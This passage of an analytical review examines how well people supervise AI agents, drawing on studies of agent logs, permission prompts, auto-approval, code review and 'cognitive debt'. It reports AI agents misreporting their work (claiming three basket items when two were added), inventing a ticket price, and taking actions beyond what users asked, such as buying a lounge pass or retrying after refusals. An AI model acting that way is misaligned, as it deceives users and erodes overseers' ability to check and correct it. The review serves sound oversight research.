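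The published counts also disagree slightly. Participants fixed defects in 40% of 35 attempts, or 14, but the fixes in the two smaller groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the group with a correct task in between, that group's rate doubles to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

### Mistakes in a computer-use agent's log

People who supervise a computer-use agent often can't run a test to check its work. They have the agent's answer and a log of what it did, usually a long list of steps with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such logs. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web while displaying its plan, actions and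 screen.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket, listing a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could watch the agent, correct it or take over. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium passes in ten of twelve.

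One participant had asked for garlic puffs and fries with the pizza. According to the log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser contained only two. In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't always find the price of a child's ticket, and in six attempts it made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. One noticed because the agent mentioned it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

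Participants sometimes saw a warning sign and chose not to follow it up. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust the agent anyway. Others thought a slightly incomplete answer was good enough, which can be reasonable when little depends on the answer.

In the second study, the researchers replaced the long log with three kinds of summary and asked participants to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked each claim to a screenshot, and 65% with a checklist of requirements for the answer. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

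Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and one wrote that they might have followed a similar process themselves. They had looked at the agent's plan rather than at how the agent carried it out. A sensible plan can still go wrong in one small step, such as reading a price from the wrong page, and an overview of the plan doesn't reveal that mistake.

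Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the checklist. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overall | 72.9% | 77.1% |
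| Time taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster, but they were also more confident when they were wrong. Both estimates are very uncertain in a study of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in false confidence barely excludes it. The gain in accuracy was too small to be meaningful.

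The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one didn't help this group catch more mistakes. The small gain came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the old interface.

The checklist may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could check whether particular facts were right but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough.

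Even when people know an agent has failed, they may need a long time to find out why. In one of the studies behind *ReUseIt* (2025), a system for building reusable web tasks, participants inspected tasks that web agents had failed to complete. They spent about half their time finding the problem and were sometimes unsure of the cause. Most of the mistakes were small but critical, such as a search filter the agent hadn't applied.

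Watching the agent as it works helps somewhat. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as a box that users must untick to avoid sharing their data. Agents often fell for these designs, but avoided more of them when a person supervised and could step in. Supervising was mentally demanding, however, and people's attention narrowed, so they still missed some of the manipulation. Most participants in the first Magentic-UI study also wanted to do something else while the agent worked.

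### Approving a dangerous command

When an agent asks permission before each action, its user can stop a mistake before it does damage, but only if they read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether users read these requests, with 1,053 paid professional testers who used its coding agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

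Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

Testers who missed the command most likely weren't looking, since it was supposed to be plainly dangerous and they were professionals. The fall during the session also looks like people getting used to clicking "approve", because a tester's skill would not normally disappear in an afternoon. But the comparison between early and late requests is only fair if Anthropic chose at random when the command appeared. People who get through 50 requests may be faster and less careful to begin with.

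The result probably overstates how readily people approve dangerous commands in their own work. The testers had none of their own code or data at stake, so their loss from a mistake, L in the earlier calculation, was close to zero. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation concerned permission requests, and they may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. Developers whose own files are at risk have more reason to read each request, but they also see such requests every day for months, which could make them less attentive than testers in a single session.

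Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to explain why an automated reviewer would replace most permission requests by default, and a low score for human reviewers makes that change look better. Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The commercial interest doesn't mean the figures are wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest flaws in the test to reverse. But the 13.6% is best read as the result for people with little reason to care, and other researchers would need to repeat the test with developers working on their own projects.

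An independent experiment found much more resistance among users from outside the software industry. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 such users to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked these seven 60% of the time.

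Yan described each action in plain language, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, so participants didn't need technical skill to recognise what the agent was about to do. More than a third of the requests should have been refused, which gave people a reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous request in what could be a very long series. These features may account for much of the difference in results, although nobody has varied them separately.

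Some of the approvals that Yan counted as failures may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. The 12 who let it read their private messages are harder to explain, though they may not have cared because the messages weren't real.

Participants reported feeling highly in control of the agent whichever of the three permission systems they used, including the one that blocked the fewest unwanted actions. Software practitioners may also overestimate their own vigilance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey in which 47.7% of respondents believed that they read permission requests carefully, whereas only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. The two groups were different people in different circumstances, so the gap can't measure how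 accurate the respondents' beliefs were. But some participants missed silent defects while rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, which is a good reason to be cautious about such beliefs.

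## Usage records of agents in everyday work

Companies that sell agents log what their users ask for, approve and stop, and software projects keep a history of who changed the code and who reviewed each change. These records cover far more people than any experiment. They also largely avoid two problems with experiments, where participants know they are being studied and rarely have much to lose if the agent makes a mistake. But the people in the records chose whether to use an agent and for which tasks, and a log can show that someone clicked "approve" without showing why.

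### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

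Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets the figures on auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise agents, rather than as automation complacency. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users supervise as much as before but direct their attention better.

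Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions isn't necessarily a sign of complacency, since the agent seems to have improved, but the success rate relies on Claude's own judgment of which tasks had succeeded.

The interruption rate is weaker support than it seems. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, but a user on auto-approve has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may be replacing refusals. Many interruptions also had little to do with mistakes. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help. Anthropic adds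 that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. Such unusually heavy users may have liked auto-approve from the start. If more cautious users tended to drop out, average use of auto-approve would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

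The news site The Decoder pointed out that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without intervening. That is only a problem if many of those steps needed intervention. To tell complacency from better-targeted supervision, we would need to know which turns contained mistakes. In an invented example, two users each have 1,000 turns, 60 of which contain a serious mistake, and each interrupts 90 times, a rate of 9%. One user stops the agent in 45 of the 60 bad turns. The other mostly interrupts when the agent seems slow, and stops it in 5 of them, about as many as chance would produce.

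Anthropic could have experts grade a sample of agent turns, then compare how often new and experienced users interrupted the bad ones on tasks of similar difficulty. Following the same people from their first session would show whether individuals interrupt bad turns more or less often as they gain experience. Experts who see only the transcript would still miss many defects that cause no visible error, so researchers would have to plant some or wait for them to cause problems.

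Interruptions are only a small part of how people supervise agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted only 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had stopped. They also left out about 30% of the code the agents wrote. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in two years of records from 800 developers, that AI users wrote substantially more code than others but also deleted significantly more.

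These developers didn't accept everything the agents produced. But developers who volunteer their logs may be more careful than most, and a language model labelled the pushback. People also push back mainly on failures they can see, so they could push back often and still miss most defects that cause no visible failure.

Over eight months, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote at least 99% of the code that users kept rose from under 20% to over 50%. Baumann and colleagues call this vibe coding, but their measure doesn't show whether anyone read the code. Even in these sessions, the most common type of user corrected the agent meticulously. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in them, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have produced better code in these sessions, or users may have looked at it less closely.

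### Approving actions and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users approve requests reflexively.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve requests reflexively. If only one request in a hundred is for something the user doesn't want, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99%. Better evidence is that most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, although they had little at stake.

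The 39% shows that users don't approve everything they see. This fits the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile. Reading a plan takes a minute or two, and a wrong approach can waste the whole session, so the loss L is large compared with the effort c of checking. A request to list the files in a folder is hardly worth reading. People who approve small actions without much scrutiny but dispute plans may be dividing their attention sensibly.

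Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or want to add a requirement, not because they have found a mistake in it. The researcher with the temperature data could improve the agent's plan considerably and still end up with swapped dates.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and about half of active terminal users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a permission request. The 97% figure therefore covers only the remaining requests. These may have been riskier than average, because users had exempted the routine ones, but the people still answering them may also have been more cautious.

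*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that users may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. One developer interviewed for the paper had refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit. Someone in that position may stop refusing because refusals don't seem to work.

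Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This fits with the idea that people miss dangerous requests, but users chose their own mode, and those doing risky work may have preferred to approve each step themselves. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably much worse than ordinary ones.

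The automated reviewer is now the default for many users, which will make new records harder to interpret. A user who never approves an action may have decided to trust the agent or may never have opened the settings.

### Who makes the decisions

Users can stop approving an agent's actions and still decide what it should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or the agent. The study separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

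On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. If people keep the skills they practise, as Bainbridge argued, we should expect them to stay better at planning than at execution. Leaving most of the execution to the agent is still risky, because the result can depend on a decision that the user never hears about. For example, a researcher might decide that all the dates should use one format, and the agent might read 03/04 as 4 March without telling them.

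The 70% may also overstate how much thinking users do. In Anthropic's earlier data, when Claude Code stopped to ask a question, the most common reason was to offer a choice of approaches. A user who picks one has made a planning decision, but the agent has done the harder work of coming up with the options.

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she states the exact rules a script must follow and catches the case it gets wrong.

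Sessions with more expert users succeeded more often. A session counted as a "verified" success if the model classified it as successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated more expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
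| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Failed with no code written after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that matched in kind of work, subject and estimated value, so experts didn't do better merely because they chose different types of task.

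Some of the gap may arise because the model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. If an agent keeps failing for reasons outside the user's control, the user may start to sound confused and get a lower expertise rating. A user who asks for tests looks more expert and also creates the evidence needed for verified success. Two users could therefore end up with equally good programs while only one is counted as an expert with a verified success.

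Anthropic couldn't see what happened after a session ended, so it could have counted sessions with silent defects as successes. If the researcher saw that all the tests had passed, thanked the agent and saved the script, her session would probably count as a verified success despite the swapped dates. The success rates are better evidence of whether people were satisfied with the result than of whether it was right. Still, the pattern agrees with the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people who rated their programming skills higher caught more silent defects.

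The share of these sessions devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, which may matter for people who are still learning. The programmers who learned Trio without AI seem to have learned from their errors, and users get less of that practice if agents make fewer errors or fix them unprompted. However, people also used agents more over this period, so the total time they spent on debugging may not have fallen.

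### Code review with and without agents

Members of a software team usually check each other's work through pull requests, proposed changes that other people can comment on, approve or send back before they become part of the program. Because GitHub and similar sites keep these discussions, researchers can see whether people review code differently once agents start writing it.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, used these records to look for automation complacency. The study, presented at the software engineering conference ESEM, used 11 measures to compare how 669 developers in 103 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) coded, tested and reviewed before and after they adopted agents. After adoption, reviews were faster, less detailed and more permissive.

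Reviews became more permissive in repositories where agents were active, but Awan found much the same change among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Whatever caused the change seems to have affected both groups, so we can't conclude from it that agents made reviewers complacent.

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that adopted agents. In an invented example, the average time to review a pull request falls from 10 hours to 6 in projects with agents, and from 11 hours to 7 in projects without them. A before-and-after comparison of the projects with agents would attribute the four-hour drop to agents. Difference-in-differences would estimate that agents had no effect, because review time fell by four hours in both groups.

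Pull request descriptions and testing changed more in the projects with agents. Descriptions became 76.8% longer, and all three measures of testing improved by smaller amounts. Developers' coding effort stayed about the same, and Awan finds no evidence that they reduced their productive effort.

The comparison group greatly weakens the case that agents caused the change in reviews, but it doesn't rule out an effect of AI. Developers in projects with no visible agent activity may still have used chat assistants, or agents that left no trace. If AI made reviews more permissive in both groups, comparing them would hide that effect. The improvements in tests and descriptions are also ambiguous, because developers may have become more careful or may have asked an agent to write both with a one-sentence prompt.

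*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same collection of pull requests. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of code written by people in the same repositories fell from 38% to 29% during the first half of 2025, so reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general.

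Both results could be right, because the studies make different comparisons. Awan tests whether code review changed more in projects with agents than in projects without them. Yu and colleagues test whether people become more lenient towards agents' code as they review more of it. Someone who approves more of the agents' code and less of their colleagues' code may have the same overall approval rate as before.

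Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments points to habituation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before, but this seems wrong, because a sensible reviewer will check less when errors become rarer. Better code also gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure its quality directly. Their data show that reviewers became more lenient, but don't establish whether this leniency was excessive.

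Reviewers may also be overloaded. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. By the time the company reached the target, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the pull requests than people did. Reviewers with twice the work may skip checks they know are worth making, more because the team is understaffed than because they trust the AI.

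Even so, the company didn't reverse or repair changes more often after merging them. This suggests that lighter review did little immediate harm, although some defects take longer to appear. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that after 718 firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and asked for revisions more often. Those reviewers seem to have been struggling to check a large volume of new code, rather than approving it carelessly.

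Studies disagree on whether people are reviewing agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same share as for code written by people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined projects at 224 organisations that work on AI, found that human review tended to decrease as signs of automation increased. The decrease was smaller in a fixed set of active projects, so part of it came from a change in which projects were in the data.

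The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. If the researcher asks an agent for a script and then approves its pull request, she could count as an independent reviewer or as an author approving her own work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* notes that this choice determines whether agents' code gets more independent review than human code or less. If she counts as an author, her script may have had no independent review.

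### More complex code

Agents may also add to what developers have to understand. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that didn't. After projects adopted agents, warnings from an automated code checker rose by about 18%. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow that increases with features such as conditions nested inside loops, rose by about 39%.

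The work got faster mainly in projects with no earlier sign of AI tools, where developers made 36% more commits (saved sets of changes) on average. In projects where developers had already used AI in their code editors, the code could become more complex with almost no lasting gain in speed. Complexity rose by 43%, while commits rose by only 3%, which was not statistically significant.

Agarwal and colleagues matched the projects on their earlier activity and adjusted for the amount of code, since larger programs are naturally more complex. But in the projects that already used AI, complexity was significantly higher than expected as early as two months before developers started using agents. Something else may have been making these programs more complex, such as an ambitious new feature that also gave the developers a reason to try an agent. The 18% rise in warnings also combines a clear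 increase in one group with a similar but statistically uncertain increase in the other.

If agents do make code more complex, cognitive debt can grow even when people read the code as carefully as before, because maintaining the program takes more understanding. The longer code that agents wrote in the zic-zac-zoe experiment may have had this effect. But a complexity score doesn't measure what anyone knows about the program. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that found no harm to maintainability when new developers extended code written with AI.

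Security weaknesses are more direct evidence that users missed something. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated scanner on the code that users kept. Per line of code, it found that sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses as sessions in which people wrote the code themselves. Developers may have accepted these weaknesses because they weren't checking for them, or because they wouldn't have recognised them anyway. Scanners also raise false alarms, and people may delegate different kinds of code from those they write by hand.

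### Why these records can't measure skill

Usage logs look the same whether a researcher accepts a script because she has read it and can see that it works or because she can no longer read it. When users auto-approve actions, review output briefly and make only a small share of execution decisions, they are doing less of the work themselves. This is a reason to worry about skill decay, but someone can leave a task to an agent for a year and still be able to do it well. People can also lose a skill without their output visibly dropping, because the agent makes up for it.

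Repeated unassisted tests would reveal such a loss of skill, but it is getting harder to find people who will work without AI, as METR (2026) found when it tried to repeat an experiment on how AI affects developers' speed. Work done during an agent's outages might serve as a rough substitute for these tests, provided that people kept working and had no other agent to use.

In METR's original experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. A new experiment began that August with 57 developers. They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.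 One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* exaggerates this by saying that developers refused to participate and METR couldn't repeat the study. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks, and it thinks the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The new results suggested a speedup, but METR considers them unreliable because the missing tasks were probably those on which AI would have helped most.

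METR thinks developers were reluctant to work without AI mainly because they expected it to save them more time than before. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Their reluctance doesn't show that they had lost any ability, since people can avoid tasks they are still able to do. A few might have been avoiding work they no longer felt able to do, but METR didn't test this.

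The same reluctance could seriously bias future studies of skill. The people who rely most on agents have had the least recent practice, so their skills are the most likely to have decayed. If they also refuse to take unassisted tests, studies will underestimate the average loss. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more of these users to take part.

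## What users report about their own skills and habits

Surveys and interviews can fill some of the gaps in usage records, because users can describe what they delegate, which checks they skip and what worries them. But users may misremember their habits, and few can measure changes in their own abilities.

### Confidence and critical thinking at work

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. About 72% were under 35, and nearly all used ChatGPT, so their answers mostly concern chat assistants. Each participant described three real tasks, and the researchers kept 936 examples. For each task, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking, such as checking code for accuracy. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, their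 own ability to do it without AI, and their ability to evaluate the result.

People reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. The odds of doing so were roughly halved with each extra point of confidence in the AI, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. The odds were about 30% higher with each extra point of confidence in themselves.

This pattern could reflect overreliance or good judgment. Lee and colleagues asked how confident people were but not whether the AI's answers were right, so we can't tell how much of the confidence was misplaced. Because they surveyed people only once, the results can't show that growing confidence made anyone think less.

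Participants usually said that thinking took less effort with AI. They reported less effort for understanding and organising information in 79% of examples, and for evaluating work in 55%. Lee and colleagues note that this could mean people thought less, or that they thought just as much with the AI's support. Some people may also have mistaken less work overall for less thinking. These answers don't show that anyone had become worse at critical thinking.

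Eighty-three participants said they didn't think critically because they trusted or relied on the AI, 55 because the task was trivial, and 44 because they lacked time, including a salesperson who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for instance because they didn't know the subject well enough.

The most common reason for taking care was fear of a bad outcome, which 116 people mentioned. A pharmacist, for example, double-checked documents for her professional record because a mistake could lead to suspension. Only 13 people said they had thought critically to build their skills. As in the earlier calculation, the benefit of practice can make a check worthwhile, but few people seem to consider that benefit.

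### What developers check and what they skip

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about their recent work with coding agents. Half used agents every day. The researchers had discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions they received, including duplicates and surveys finished implausibly fast. One discarded answer began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that an AI wrote it.

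| What developers said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Compare the agent's code with the requirements | 63% |
| Watch the agent's output and step in when needed | 57% |
| Read the diffs | 56% |
| Rely on automated tests | 38% |
| Have another developer review the code | 21% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |

Developers who checked the code carefully didn't always check what the agent did while writing it. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a risky command or connecting to an outside service, without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A diff doesn't show everything an agent did, such as opening a file of passwords, so reading it can't replace checking the agent's actions.

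Developers who knew about the risks were more likely to skip close review. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since a developer may know from experience that a particular command is harmless.

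The developers' answers suggest they skip checks mainly because checking takes so much effort. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Understanding code they hadn't written was the most demanding. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

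In the survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities explained only 2%. If developers set autonomy according to the stakes, we would expect the kind of activity to matter a lot. But this doesn't show that they ignore the stakes, because much of the remaining variation may come from individual developers treating activities differently for good reasons. Still, developers most often gave agents a lot of autonomy in testing, even though tests are often the main visible check on an agent's code.

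Many developers deliberately limit their use of AI. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Oertel and colleagues interviewed 33 of the people who had searched for planted errors. Seven said they avoided AI for hobby projects or when learning something new, and another seven said they asked it for less code at a time.

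Park and colleagues found similar habits in 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. Some developers read the code and questioned the agent while it worked. Others wrote an outline of the program and had the agent fill it in, or kept the hardest design decisions for themselves. Several said that a detailed plan let them leave the agent alone for longer, and one found that planning gave them a clear understanding of the program before any code existed. But the researchers chose the threads with the most discussion of supervision, so these developers probably think about it more than most.

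The share of people who seem worried about overreliance depends on how researchers ask. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 11 of 20 interviewees named blind trust, overreliance, or a loss of understanding, learning or ownership as the biggest overlooked risk. But only about 15% of survey respondents described overreliance when asked an open question. Both figures measure how readily the problem comes to mind, not how often it occurs.

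### Three meanings of "cognitive debt"

Much of this worry is now called "cognitive debt". The metaphor comes from "technical debt", a programmer's term from 1992 for the extra work created later by releasing code before it is ready. People use "cognitive debt" to mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, used the term for a decline in mental engagement. They had 54 people write essays in three groups of 18, one using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one using no tools. The participants were Boston-area college students writing on SAT topics, according to the public radio station WBUR (2025). Each person used the same method for the first three sessions. Eighteen returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had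 used no tools wrote with ChatGPT.

As the students wrote, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. Connectivity, meaning how closely the signals at different electrodes were related, was weakest in the ChatGPT group. These students also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When they wrote without ChatGPT in the fourth session, some measures of connectivity were still low. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT users had "consistently underperformed" over four months.

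That conclusion is much too strong. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The original paper describes up to 1,000 statistical analyses of the brain recordings but doesn't make clear how the researchers guarded against chance findings. It also gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session. Lower brain connectivity might reflect a different strategy or less motivation, and it doesn't measure ability.

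The trouble with quoting is more believable, but no more surprising than the agent users' failure to recognise their own zic-zac-zoe code. Only the fourth session of the essay study bears on lasting effects, and it had the fewest participants. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists warned against reading too much into the experiment.

The second meaning is a gap in one person's understanding of a particular piece of work, which some researchers call comprehension debt. The experiments on planted errors and zic-zac-zoe measured this gap directly. The gap doesn't imply that the person's abilities have changed, and she can close it by studying the code.

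In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria, uses "cognitive debt" to mean a whole team's loss of shared understanding. She describes a student team whose project stalled in week eight because simple changes kept breaking other parts of the program. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together.

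Storey argues that no single person has to understand the whole system, as long as the team's combined knowledge covers what it needs. If the researcher with the temperature data forgets how her script works, her team may not have a gap as long as a colleague knows. Storey also distinguishes cognitive debt from "intent debt", which arises when nobody writes down what a system is for or why it works as it does. Her student team illustrates the problem well, but student projects also fell apart before AI. She accepts that the problem is old but argues that AI makes it grow faster.

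The three meanings might be connected. Oertel and colleagues describe Choudhuri and colleagues' survey of 299 science and engineering students. Choudhuri and colleagues propose a cycle in which repeated delegation weakens people's ability to work alone, which leads them to delegate more. The students who used AI routinely because they trusted it reported less reflection and less need to understand. The proposed cycle could explain this, but it could also be that less reflective students choose to use AI more.

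### What teams say it costs them

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by people who work in software. Writers said the time they saved on coding went to reviewing and debugging. Some avoided changing parts of a system that they no longer trusted themselves to understand. Others said that difficult work had piled up on the few colleagues who still knew the system, or that newcomers took longer to learn it because nobody could explain the code. One source gave an illustrative example, not based on measurement, of a ten-minute repair that can become "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system.

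The review is a useful catalogue of possible costs, but it can't show how common they are, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. They searched for articles about lost understanding, so teams without the problem had little chance of appearing. Storey, a co-author of the review, popularised the term "cognitive debt" in a blog post a month before the number of articles peaked in March 2026. The post may have helped some writers recognise an experience they already had and led others to reinterpret ordinary confusion as cognitive debt.

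van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, report a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a software conference. Several participants were content not to understand a component if they could limit the damage it might do and measure its behaviour from outside. One regretted that people now ask the AI instead of a colleague, which breaks a link through which experience used to pass. The organisers add a mechanism of their own, "fly-by approval", in which people consent to an agent's requests as automatically as they dismiss cookie banners. But this was a small group, and most of the participants who gave their job details were academics.

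Van Heesch and colleagues distinguish cognitive debt from skill decay, but first-person accounts often blur the two. One writer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues accepted features without reviewing them and ended up with "no firm mental model" of their own projects. The writer was describing lost understanding, and may have been as good a programmer as ever. A participant in the conference discussion was trying to prevent a loss of skill, and kept some tasks away from AI because "I fear that I will lose the skills myself". One person interviewed by Oertel and colleagues came closer to describing an effect on skill, saying of AI that "if I don't do things myself, I don't learn them properly".

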